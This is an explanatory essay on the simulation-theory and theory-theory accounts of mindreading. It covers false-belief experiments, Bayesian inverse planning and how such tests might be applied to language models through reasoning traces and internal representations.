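# Simulation theory and theory theory: how the two accounts of mindreading bear on tests of machines

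## What does it mean to attribute a mental state, and how is it tested?

Attributing a mental state means working out what another agent believes, wants, knows, feels or intends. Philosophers and psychologists also call this mindreading, and they have argued for four decades over how people do it. The same argument now bears on computer programs that answer questions about what the characters in a story think.

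The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an everyday example. Steve has just left home. You know that he wants a banana, and that he believes there are none left in the kitchen but still some at the local grocery store. So you know why he went out and where he is going, and you can meet him at the store or use his absence to prepare a surprise party.

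That example involves three related tasks: predicting what Steve will do next, explaining why he did what he did, and naming a belief or desire, such as his belief that the store has bananas. A person can often do one without the others. A neighbour who has watched Steve walk to the store at six every evening can predict his route without thinking about bananas. Explaining an action means working back from it, and usually more than one explanation fits, since Steve might want milk or some air. Naming a mental state from behaviour is harder still, because we can infer what an agent thinks from its actions only by assuming something about what it wants, and vice versa. If Steve walks straight past the store, he may no longer like bananas, or he may not know that the store sells them. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this point about chimpanzees in *Commentary on three papers about animal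 cognition* (1978), but it applies generally.

A test that requires only a prediction may therefore not measure attribution. For most of the history of testing, researchers have tried to get around this problem.

### The chimpanzee experiments

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase "theory of mind" in a paper that asked whether a chimpanzee imputes mental states to people. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee experienced with laboratory tasks. They showed her videotapes of a person with a problem, whereas earlier researchers had given apes problems to solve themselves. In the tapes, a caged actor struggled to reach bananas that hung too high or lay outside the bars, sometimes with a box in the way. The trainer paused each tape in its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so he could not cue her. She chose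 correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from the box. In a later series, she chose a key for an actor locked in a cage and a burning wick for an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working.

Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, as an animal can by association. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that she credited the actor with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. They also considered a third explanation, which they called empathy, in which Sarah puts herself in the actor's place and picks what she would do there. Philosophers later defended a similar view as simulation theory. Premack and Woodruff saw that they could test it by changing the actor, since Sarah's choices should stay the same if she considers only what she would do herself.

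Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems again with a man whom the chimpanzee Sarah did not much like, and offered photographs of mishaps alongside the solutions. She picked the good outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer and twice in eight for the other man. They counted this against empathy, but the result is weak evidence, because on their own preferred reading Sarah was choosing what she wanted to happen rather than predicting what would. A more direct test compared an adult and a four-year-old facing the same six tasks. Sarah mostly chose the correct solution for both, and the experimenters remembered afterwards that children of about that age can do all six.

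In a footnote to the paper, Premack and Woodruff raise a difficulty that has never been fully resolved. An empathiser who asks what she would do if she were a three-year-old needs to know what three-year-olds know, and they doubted that anyone could distinguish knowing this from having a theory of mind.

### The false-belief task

The commentators on the paper saw a more basic problem, which Bloom and German (2000) explain in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, crediting the reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett among others. Suppose I know that the chocolate is in the basket, and I see you hunting for food. I can predict that you will look in the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without considering what you believe. As long as your beliefs are true, I can predict correctly from either the facts or your beliefs. The two lead to different predictions only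 when you believe something false. Bennett's commentary contains a similar proposal, which is to let the chimpanzee see someone turn a key, or sneak a box away, while the actor is not looking.

Dennett's idea came from a puppet show he watched in 1964, according to the show notes for *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an interview with him on the podcast Neurodiving. He also thought that testers should watch for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter rather than rely on verbal questions, which he believed would make the results impossible to interpret. Psychologists used false beliefs in their tests, as he had suggested, but still relied on verbal questions.

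Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment in 1983. Their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, describes stories for children aged three to nine in which a character puts an object in one place and someone moves it while the character is away. In the best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. The children are asked where Maxi will look for it. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes the central result, which is that five-year-olds point to the box, while children between three and four point to the cupboard.

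Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith made the task simple enough for children with autism. Their version, with two dolls called Sally and Anne, became the standard one:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in a box. The child sees this and Sally does not.
4. Sally comes back.
5. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

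The right answer is the basket. In the 1985 study, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds gave it, as did 86% of children with Down syndrome, but only 20% of the autistic children, who were older than either group. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes evidence from many countries that younger children score below chance because they consistently name the place where the object really is, and that they rise above chance typically in the preschool years. Their error is egocentric, in that they attribute their own knowledge to someone who does not share it. Whether infants or apes understand false beliefs remains in dispute.

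A pass shows that the child did not simply report where the marble is, but not that the child attributed a false belief to Sally. With only two hiding places, a child could reason "Sally did not see, so she will get it wrong" and choose the basket without considering where Sally believes the marble is. The rule "say the first place in the story" also works. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, meaning a surface regularity that gives the right answer without attributing mental states. One defence is a true-belief control, a matched story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble and the right answer becomes the box. Another is a third container, because "she will get it wrong" then no longer identifies a single place.

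Even when a child passes the test without a shortcut, the result doesn't show whether the child used a theory or a simulation. Davies observes that passing rules out what Gordon calls total projection, which is treating other people as if they were in one's own position in every respect. To go beyond total projection, the child could use a theory about beliefs or imagine being Sally more carefully.

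Failing the Sally-Anne task is harder to interpret than passing it, because the task requires more than an understanding of belief. Bloom and German note that children must also follow two characters through a story, remember both where the marble was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. They also describe a task that doesn't involve false beliefs, in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, so their trouble with Sally-Anne may have little to do with understanding minds. Older autistic children, however, pass the photograph task and still fail Sally-Anne, which does suggest a specific difficulty with belief. Two-year-olds, who are too young to pass Sally-Anne, already adjust to what other people know. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela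 O'Neill that Bloom and German describe, toddlers who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if their parent had been absent when it was put there.

The Sally-Anne task also tests only the understanding of false belief, which is one of several things children learn about minds. Wellman describes a sequence that North American and European preschoolers follow fairly regularly. They learn first that people can want different things, then that people can believe different things, then that they can be ignorant, then that they can have false beliefs, and last that they can hide what they feel.

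### Why "theory of mind" is a misleading name

Premack and Woodruff used the word "theory" because nobody observes a belief directly, and a system of inferences that yields predictions from unobservable states resembles a theory. But "theory of mind" became the name for the ability itself, and it sounds like an explanation of that ability. Saying that a four-year-old "has a theory of mind" seems to grant that she has a theory and applies it, which is what the two sides dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the term inappropriate for this reason, though it uses the term as its title. Even researchers who have long worked with the term are wary of it. Leslie, Friedman and German (2004), in *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'*, put it in quotation marks and argue that the ability starts out as a specialised mechanism in the brain rather than as a theory. It is safest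 to use "theory of mind" only for the ability and to leave open what the ability rests on.

The view that mindreading rests on a theory is called theory theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, Adam Morton introduced the name in 1980 to stress that the claim "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one.

Theory theory holds that people attribute mental states by applying stored knowledge of how such states arise and cause action. A person asked about Sally draws on a general principle, for instance that people who have not seen an object move believe it is still where they left it.

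Simulation theory holds that people attribute mental states to others by applying their own mental processes to the other person's situation. Asked where Sally will look for her marble, a person imagines having left it in the basket and seen nothing since, decides where to look, and attributes that decision to Sally.

Historians and philosophers were already arguing about simulation-like ideas in the 1940s. Davies dates the present form of the debate to 1986, when Robert Gordon published "Folk psychology as simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and functionalism".

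### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers use a vast body of writing to adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well. They then train it further to give useful answers. To reply to a question, the program adds one piece of text at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. A researcher can give it the Sally-Anne task simply by typing in the story.

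The answer is harder to interpret. Bloom and German wrote that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed a false-belief task would be big news, and they were right, because neither could have read about the task beforehand. But a language model's training text probably includes the Sally and Anne story many times, along with the answer. Dennett's worry about verbal questions also applies, since a typed exchange gives the tester no laughter to watch for.

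Researchers have two further kinds of evidence. One is the reasoning trace, the text that many models write before they answer. A trace might list who was in the room when Anne moved the marble and end with the conclusion that Sally will look in the basket. The model generates this text in the same way as any other, and the calculation that produces the answer need not follow the written steps, even though the trace reads like a record of the method.

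The other kind of evidence comes from inside the program. A model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each word. Each list is an internal representation. To read one, a researcher collects these lists from many stories, some in which Sally sees the move and some in which she misses it, and looks for a simple statistical rule that sorts the two kinds of story from the numbers alone. If the rule also works on new stories, the numbers carry information about what Sally saw, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher can alter the representation directly, which nobody can do with a four-year-old. The researcher stops the calculation partway through a story in which Sally missed the move, swaps in the numbers from a story in which she watched it, and lets the program continue. If the answer changes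 from "basket" to "box", the swapped numbers helped to produce the new answer.

Telling simulation from the use of a theory has a practical purpose, because two systems can get the same score on the original story, and that score doesn't show where either will go wrong. One system might have stored the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Another might set aside its own information about the box, take on Sally's knowledge and work out where it would look itself. Both answer "basket". If Anne moves the marble every afternoon and Sally has come to expect it, the first system still answers "basket" if it has only that rule, while the second can reach "box" by starting from what Sally knows. If Sally is very forgetful, the second system, which has a perfect memory, still answers "basket" unless something prompts it to adjust, while the first needs only one more stored fact,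 about forgetful people.

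## What does theory theory claim?

According to theory theorists, the stored knowledge is a set of general principles about how perception produces beliefs, how beliefs and desires affect one another, and how beliefs and desires together produce action.

Hardly anyone could write the principles down. Davies compares them to grammar. An English speaker hears at once that "the boys is here" is wrong, and many linguists explain this by supposing that she knows rules she cannot state. Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that it guides what she does without her awareness. Theory theorists think people have tacit knowledge of psychology in the same sense. Their view can therefore be true even if we don't notice ourselves consulting a theory when we guess where a friend has gone.

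In the early 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis proposed treating the platitudes that everyone accepts about the mind as a theory that gives words like "belief" their meaning. A belief is then whatever state plays the part that the platitudes assign to beliefs. Psychologists have mostly meant a less accessible, tacit theory, whose inferences run automatically and unconsciously, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

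### The belief-desire generalisation

The central principle connects belief and desire to action:

> If an agent wants G and believes that doing A will bring about G, then, other things equal, the agent will tend to do A.

This alone cannot tell anyone where Sally will look for her marble, because it doesn't cover how she came by her beliefs. With a few more principles the whole inference goes like this:

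1. Sally saw the marble go into the basket. People generally believe what they see, so she came to believe that it was there.
2. She was out of the room when Anne moved it, and nobody told her. People keep a belief until something gives them reason to change it, so she still believes that the marble is in the basket.
3. People draw the obvious conclusions from their beliefs, so she believes that looking in the basket will get her the marble.
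4. She wants the marble.
5. By the belief-desire generalisation, she will look in the basket.

The person reasoning this way knows that the marble is in the box, but does not use that fact to work out what Sally believes. She also never asks what she would do in Sally's place. If she learns that Sally was watching through the window, step 2 fails and the answer changes.

The same principle works in reverse. An observer who sees Sally open the basket can look for a desire and a belief that would have led her to do it. The observer then needs a way to choose among the pairs that fit.

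### What makes it a theory

A child could correctly predict where Sally will look by using the single rule "people look for objects where they last saw them". According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Ted Ruffman and Josef Perner suggested in 2005 that infants use this rule. They were responding to an experiment in which 15-month-olds appeared to understand false beliefs. The rule links what a person saw to what she does without mentioning belief. It is not a theory, because a theory is coherent and abstract, and uses one causal model for both prediction and explanation.

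Coherence means that the principles depend on one another. If I learn that Sally was wearing a blindfold, I change my mind about what she saw, and therefore about what she believes and where she will look. I also change my mind about whether the empty basket will surprise her, whereas the infant's rule has no bearing on surprise.

The principles are abstract in that they concern states nobody can observe, so they apply to situations that look nothing alike, such as a lost marble and a trip to buy bananas. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars illustrated this in 1956 with a myth about ancestors who could talk only about behaviour. One of them, Jones, suggests that people's sensible actions come from something like silent speech inside them. Jones introduces thoughts to explain what he can see, much as a physicist might introduce an unseen particle.

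The single causal model lets a person predict actions from mental states and explain actions by inferring the mental states behind them. A neighbour who has only noticed that Steve walks to the store at six can predict the walk but not explain it. Some philosophers deny that explanation is prediction in reverse. They think we often explain an action by telling enough of someone's story to make it seem reasonable, even though the story would not have let us predict it. Researchers at Yale have since built a test for language models on these three marks.

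A theory can be false, and the philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday psychology is a bad theory and that beliefs may not exist, much as witches do not. A theory theorist can reject his conclusion, because theory theory is the claim that people use a theory to understand each other, whether that theory is good or bad.

### Child scientists and inborn modules

Theory theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992, and Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff in a 1997 book, that children acquire it the way scientists develop theories. On their account, a child predicts what someone will do, notices when the prediction fails, adds an assumption to her theory to account for the failure, and replaces the theory after repeated failures.

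Children learn about desires before beliefs, which fits theory theory well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory theory, two-year-olds already understand what would satisfy a given desire and how desires relate to emotions. A theory with only desires predicts much of what people do, because people usually know where to find what they want, but it can't explain why someone who wants chocolate walks to an empty box. A child who meets enough such cases has a reason to add beliefs, which can be mistaken, to the theory. Wellman described a change at about age four from a "copy" theory of mind to a "representational" one, which allows for false beliefs.

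In Perner's version, three-year-olds are at an intermediate stage where they have a single concept, "prelief", that does not separate pretending from believing. On this account, they can understand someone who acts as if a banana were a telephone, but not someone who has a false belief. The psychologist Paul Harris objected that three-year-olds readily use context to tell pretence from belief.

The order also varies somewhat between cultures. In studies of more than 500 preschoolers in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, 80% followed the usual sequence, in which children grasp that people can believe different things before grasping that a person can be ignorant. Chinese and Iranian children learn these two in the opposite order. Wellman points out that Chinese parents talk to their children more about knowing, and American parents more about thinking. If children build their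 theories from evidence, they should first learn what they hear about most. The cultural difference is only mild evidence against an inborn theory, since some proponents of an inborn theory accept that experience adjusts it.

Gopnik also argues from children's mistakes about themselves. In an experiment that she and Janet Astington published in 1988, children saw a Smarties box, said it held sweets, and then found a pencil inside. The experimenters asked what a friend would say was in the box, and what the child had thought was in it before it was opened. Children who answered one question correctly tended to answer the other correctly too. This makes sense if both answers require the concept of a false belief, but it would be strange if children simply remembered their own thoughts. Against this, some evidence suggests that children recognise their own ignorance before they recognise anyone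 else's.

Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen defend the rival version, in which the knowledge is inborn and held in a module, a mental mechanism that handles only one subject. Leslie's module takes in information about people's behavior and produces descriptions with four parts: an agent, an attitude, the thing the attitude is about, and the attitude's content. In Sally's case, the parts are Sally, believing, her marble, and "it is in the basket". When a child sees her mother hold a banana to her ear, the parts can be her mother, pretending, the banana, and "it is a telephone".

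Pretence is central to Leslie's argument. At about 18 months, children pretend and, on his analysis, understand pretence in others, so he concludes that the module is already working. To explain why they fail the Sally-Anne task for another two years or more, he proposes that the module attributes true beliefs to people by default, and that a separate mechanism, which matures later, has to suppress this default.

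This accounts for the results with photographs. Three-year-olds fail both tasks because they cannot yet suppress the default, and autistic children fail only Sally-Anne because their module is impaired. Low general intelligence doesn't explain the autistic children's difficulty, since those in the 1985 study had a higher IQ (82) than the children with Down syndrome (64). Perner thinks the underlying problem is difficulty shifting attention, which would explain the low Sally-Anne scores but makes the success with photographs harder to understand.

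The brain evidence is mixed. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found in 2003 that the right temporo-parietal junction is much more active when people think about false beliefs than when they think about outdated photographs. But the Stanford entry notes that this region is also active in tasks involving recall and general reasoning, and that its selective response to mental states develops only between about ages six and eleven. That is late for an inborn mechanism that supposedly works in infancy.

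A module need not be inborn. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes compares mindreading to literacy, which nobody is born with but which becomes specialised and automatic through teaching. There is also some doubt about whether a module counts as a theory, and the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists modularity as a separate approach. Grouping modularity with theory theory is reasonable when comparing them with simulation, because on both accounts people read minds by using information about minds, whether they gathered it as children or inherited it.

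### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the view a mathematical form. They assume that people expect one another to act roughly rationally, which means choosing efficient ways to get what they want given what they believe. A planning program can turn this expectation into numbers. Given a goal and a layout, it calculates how likely each action is. To infer a goal from an action, one runs the calculation in reverse with Bayes' rule:

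P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is how likely a goal is once we have seen what the agent did. It is proportional to how likely those actions would be if the agent had that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand (the prior). The same rule works for beliefs.

Suppose Maya likes apples. She walks past a closed box to a basket of apples fifty steps further on. What does she think is in the box? Suppose that before she moved, there was a 0.3 chance that she thought it held only oranges and a 0.7 chance that she thought it held apples. She will very probably walk past if she thinks it holds only oranges, but she probably won't if she thinks it holds apples, because she would walk the extra fifty steps for nothing.

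| What Maya thinks is in the box | Prior | Chance that she walks past | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only oranges | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Apples | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The posterior, or updated probability, is each product divided by the sum of the two. For the belief that was unlikely at first, this is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, so seeing her walk past has made it the more probable one.

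We can infer less about Maya's beliefs from a short detour than from a long one. In the model that Baker and colleagues used, the probability of an action falls exponentially with the effort it takes, at a rate set by a number, β. The higher β is, the more reliably the agent takes the best option. To give Maya a 0.1 chance of walking fifty needless steps, β must be about 0.044 per step. If the basket were only ten steps further on, the same β would make that chance about 0.39, and the posterior for oranges would be only 0.50.

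As Bennett's point about belief and desire implies, the inference also depends on how sure we are of what Maya wants. Suppose the basket holds both fruits and there is a 0.2 chance that she prefers oranges, in which case the 0.9 and the 0.1 change places. The probability that she thinks the box holds only oranges is then about 0.55 instead of 0.79, because she may have walked past the box believing it was full of apples she didn't want.

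The model that explains Maya's walk also predicts her next one. Before we saw her move, the chance of her walking past the box was 0.34, the sum of the two products. If she comes back tomorrow without learning anything new about the box, the chance that she walks past it again is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1, or about 0.74.

Baker and colleagues compared models of this kind with people's judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. They were told that the dots were aliens. The animation stopped partway and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When an alien went around the wall instead of through the gap, viewers thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. The predictions of the best inverse planning model, in which aliens occasionally change goals,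 correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.97.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because a crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96. The rule and the planning model differed only in a small set of trials where the last step was ambiguous but the earlier route was informative. In those trials people used the whole route, as the planning model did. The third experiment distinguished the two better by asking 23 people to predict an alien's path from a new starting point after they had seen its earlier journeys. A planning model that allowed for stops along the way scored 0.96, while an extended version of the crude rule scored 0.54. But the model that did best in the first experiment also scored only 0.54. How well inverse planning fits therefore depends heavily on which goals the researchers include in the model.

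These experiments covered only goals. The models assumed that the aliens knew the layout of the maze, and Baker and colleagues left inferences about belief, like the one in Maya's case, for later work. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) argue that models of this type generally take beliefs as given, and that theory theorists have not specified how people work out what someone else believes. Their example is Sam, who sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She will think it holds chocolate unless a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label. To know what Sam believes, we need to know what information she came across, in what order and from whom, and how far she trusts those sources. The 0.3 in Maya's case depends on a similar history. Gurney and Marsella formally specify how to work out such histories and provide a program to show that the specification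 is coherent.

Inverse planning can be read as a mathematical form of theory theory, and Baker and colleagues say that formalising an intuitive theory was one of their original aims, but they concede that a simulation theorist could accept the same model. The planner in the model could be a stored description of how people choose, or the observer's own ability to plan, run as a simulation with Maya's beliefs as input. The calculations are the same either way, so a good fit to people's judgements does not favour either view. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how observers themselves plan in a given setting and checking whether this predicts how they interpret other people in the same setting.

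### Is the theory too big, too vague or too hard to apply?

People predict each other in a huge range of situations, and critics doubt that anyone could store enough generalisations to do this. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argued that the theory would be too great a burden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation, a simulator has "no need to store general information about what makes people tick".

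The natural reply is that a few abstract principles can cover a great many cases. Inverse planning supports this. Some earlier programs for recognising people's plans had to be given the probability of each action under each goal, or else estimate it from a large body of observed behaviour. A planner can calculate these probabilities for new layouts. This saves storage but requires more calculation, and because finding the best plan for an agent with incomplete knowledge is intractable in general, a model has to approximate. A planner also covers only sensible choices. Predicting that Maya will forget the apples, or sulk, requires further generalisations about memory and mood, and it is unclear how many there are.

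The phrase "other things equal" causes a different problem. The belief-desire generalisation is false without it. Maya may want an apple, believe there are some in the basket, and stay where she is because she is tired, late, or afraid of the dog beside it. But adding the phrase risks reducing the generalisation to the claim that people do what they have reason to do except when they don't.

Probabilities help, because Maya could prove wrong the claim that she walks past nine times in ten. But a probability gives only how often exceptions happen, not when. The simplest model in the maze experiments gave an alien one fixed goal, so it could account for a detour only as random error. It fitted people's judgements worst in the first experiment, and models that could explain a detour as a change of mind or an errand did better. So theory theorists can answer the charge of emptiness to the extent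 that they can replace "other things equal" with particular causes, which they have done much more fully for simple movements than for everyday life.

The hardest question is how people know which facts are relevant. Maya has thousands of beliefs and dozens of desires. The distance to the basket matters to her choice. The colour of the box presumably doesn't, but it would if she had learned that the grower packs apples in red boxes. The belief-desire generalisation doesn't specify which facts to consider. In the maze experiments, the researchers selected the relevant facts themselves by marking the possible goals and telling the viewers that aliens cannot walk through walls. Maya's table also starts with two possible beliefs already chosen.

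The philosopher Heidi Maibom replies that people's knowledge of minds is more like a set of adjustable models than a fixed list of laws. Someone wondering what Fred will do when he finds the café closed starts with a general model of belief, desire and action, and fills it in with what she knows about Fred and the neighbourhood. Maibom accepts that the core theory does not contain this knowledge, but thinks a flexible model can use it. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how the person picks out the relevant knowledge from everything else she knows.

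The problem is worse for a sealed module like those Jerry Fodor described, which cannot consult a person's general knowledge at all. It is less serious for Leslie's account, because knowledge and instruction can influence his suppression mechanism. A child scientist can draw on anything she knows, but she still has to search through it. We somehow solve this problem when we choose for ourselves, since a person deciding whether to stop at a box doesn't first list everything that makes no difference. Simulation theorists propose that we use the same ability to understand other people.

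## What does simulation theory claim?

According to simulation theorists, an observer predicts what Maya will do by giving his own decision-making mechanism Maya's beliefs and desires instead of his own and seeing what decision it produces.

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from a textbook on aerodynamics, or she can put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. If she only imagines the wind tunnel, she has no model to observe and must again rely on what she knows about planes. Someone predicting what another person will do has a real model to use, her own mind. Stich and Nichols reject simulation theory, but its defenders accept the comparison.

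### The procedure

Suppose the closed box is full of apples, but Maya thinks it holds only oranges. The basket of apples is still fifty steps further on. An observer who knows all this can predict what Maya will do in five steps:

1. She adopts pretend inputs. She imagines wanting an apple, and for the moment takes it that the box holds only oranges and the basket holds apples.
2. She quarantines her own beliefs and desires where they differ from Maya's. Her knowledge that the box is full of apples stays out, and so does her wish for a coffee.
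3. She feeds the pretend inputs to the mechanism that makes her own decisions. It treats them as it would treat real ones and produces a decision to walk on to the basket.
4. She stops the decision from causing action, so she stays in her chair. Philosophers call this running the mechanism "off-line".
5. She assigns the result to Maya, and expects her to walk past the box.

The observer never uses the belief-desire generalisation. She doesn't have to know it, as long as her own decisions conform to it.

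Her pretend beliefs also differ in subject from the thoughts a theory theorist would attribute to her. A theory of minds applies to thoughts like "Maya believes that the box holds only oranges", while a simulator's pretend belief is simply "the box holds only oranges", which is about fruit. Davies recommends using this difference to distinguish the two views. If the observer instead started from the hypothesis "I believe that the box holds only oranges" and moved to "I intend to walk on", her reasoning could match each step of a derivation in a psychological theory, and it would be hard to deny that she tacitly knew the theory.

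Pretend beliefs cannot be completely quarantined from real ones. Gordon's original example, which Davies quotes, is a man who imagines hearing footsteps in his basement and asks himself what to do. He pretends only that there are footsteps. He really believes that footsteps would mean an intruder and that an intruder would be awful, and he couldn't reach a decision without these beliefs. Pretend and real beliefs also combine in ordinary inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who imagines that Rome is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, can go on to imagine that people in Rome speak French.

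So the simulator has to work out which of her own beliefs Maya shares. Simulation theorists say she starts by treating all of them as shared and excludes one when she notices a relevant difference between herself and Maya. This reduces the problem of relevance, because her decision mechanism already ignores the colour of the box, but she still has to notice which differences matter. If she misses one, she uses her own belief to predict what Maya will do, so simulation theorists expect egocentric errors.

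Dennett objected in 1987 that pretending to be someone is really a way of theorising about them. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about bridges, and Dennett asked why pretending to be Maya should be any different. Goldman replied that a simulation can succeed without a theory if the simulator starts from states like the other person's and then goes through a process like the other person's. A person cannot meet the second condition for a bridge, but can usually meet it for another person.

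The philosopher Frank Jackson answered that the simulator must then be assuming that people are psychologically alike, which is already some theory. But simulation can work because people are alike, even if the simulator doesn't assume that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to salt, which dissolves because of its molecular structure, without any theory of chemistry. This seems a good answer for the ordinary case, but a weaker one when the other person is unlike the simulator. Premack and Woodruff's empathiser, who wants to know what a three-year-old would do, needs some source of facts about three-year-olds.

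The decision mechanism might itself contain a theory. Fodor thinks that people make their own choices by consulting a tacit theory of decision. Stich and Nichols concede that simulation theory would still be right if people predicted others by reusing that mechanism. They defend the view that people understand others by using a separate store of psychological knowledge, which they don't use to make their own decisions.

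### Working backwards from an action

Explaining why Maya walked past the box is harder than predicting that she would, because the decision mechanism runs only from beliefs and desires to a decision. To explain her decision, the simulator has to guess at her beliefs and desires, run the mechanism on each guess, and check the result against what she did.

| Pretend desire | Pretend belief | Simulated decision | Fits what Maya did? |
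|---|---|---|---|
| An apple | The box holds apples | Stop at the box | No |
| An apple | The box holds only oranges | Walk on | Yes |
| Some exercise | The box holds apples | Walk on | Yes |
| An apple | The box holds somebody else's apples | Walk on | Yes |

Simulation rules out the first guess, but it didn't supply any of the four and cannot choose between the other three. The observer chooses partly by using what she knows about Maya, for instance that Maya hates exercise, or that Maya saw someone fill the box with oranges this morning. When that knowledge doesn't settle the choice, according to Stich and Nichols, Goldman has the observer prefer whatever beliefs would be natural for the observer herself. Under Gordon's "principle of least pretending", she prefers the explanation that departs least from what she believes about the world.

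On Gordon's principle, what an observer believes about the box affects how she explains Maya's walk. An observer who thinks the box holds oranges can reach the second explanation without pretending anything about it. One who knows it holds apples has to pretend, and may find it easier to suppose that Maya wants some exercise. In inverse planning, the prior favors some explanations over others, and it can come from evidence about Maya instead of the observer's own beliefs about the box.

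Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that inverse planning ought to mean working backwards in this way. Baker and colleagues allowed that the planner in their model could be either the observer's own or a stored description of one. Gordon asks why a brain that already has a planner would devote resources to a second one.

He also describes how the observer adjusts the inputs to her simulation of another person. By default, she includes every fact that guides her own planning. When someone absorbed in a phone strolls into a deep puddle, she disconnects the fact that there is a puddle, which treats him as ignorant of it. To simulate a false belief, she must also add an "as if" fact. If the observer only disconnected the fact that the box holds apples, the simulated Maya wouldn't know what was in it and might well lift the lid before walking another fifty steps. To explain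 why Maya walks straight past, the observer has to add that the box holds only oranges.

On this account, crediting someone with knowledge takes no extra operation, crediting her with ignorance takes one, and crediting her with a false belief takes two. Gordon thinks this explains why some animals and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief. The account also fits the finding that preschoolers usually understand ignorance before false belief, though a theory theorist can also explain this order by saying that children learn the simpler parts of the theory first. Gordon does not settle how the brain finds the right "as if" fact among all those it could try.

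### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

The founders of simulation theory disagree about the fifth step, assigning the result to the other person. Goldman thinks that this step requires introspection. The simulation leaves the observer in a pretend state, and she must recognise what kind of state it is before she can say that Maya has decided or fears something. He thinks introspection works like perception, detecting the type of a mental state from its properties in the brain. The observer then projects a state of that type onto Maya, so she must already have the concepts of deciding and fearing. In *Simulation Theory*, Goldman (2005) also says she can correct the result afterwards with stored information about how Maya differs from her, which makes his view a hybrid.

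If we read other minds by first reading our own, some creatures or patients should be able to introspect but not understand anyone else. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that nobody has found such a case.

Gordon rejects the step from "me" to "her". In his version, the observer recentres rather than imagining herself at the box. Much as an actor becomes a character, she imagines the scene so that "I" refers to Maya and "now" to the moment when Maya reaches the box. She then decides as Maya, so she has no decision of her own to project onto Maya. She also doesn't need introspection to find out what Maya believes. To learn whether Maya thinks there are apples in the basket, she asks, still as Maya, whether there are apples in the basket.

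Carruthers points out that this last method works for belief but not for much else. Asking whether there are apples in the basket doesn't show whether Maya hopes or fears that there are. Goldman objects that Gordon describes what the observer imagines but not what her mind is doing, since she doesn't turn into Maya. Imagining being in a state is also different from believing that Maya is in it. This objection seems right if the question is how people attribute mental states.

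Gordon argues that we seldom explain actions by citing mental states. We say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle, and we mention her beliefs only when the facts we share with her fail to explain what she did. Gordon quotes a message from Rebecca Saxe, a leading theory theorist, who agrees that explanations citing mental states are the exception, so the observation doesn't favour simulation by itself. He replies that a simulator gets the shared facts automatically, because her own planner already uses them, whereas a theory theorist has to add them to the theory.

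Heal limits simulation to thoughts that follow rationally from one another because of what they are about. Suppose Maya wants an apple, thinks the nearest ones are in the basket, and decides to go there. Anyone can follow her reasoning by thinking the same things. But if Maya has taken a sleeping pill, an observer can't work out what happens next by pretending to have taken one, and needs information about the pill. The observer could take a pill too, but Heal wouldn't count that as simulation.

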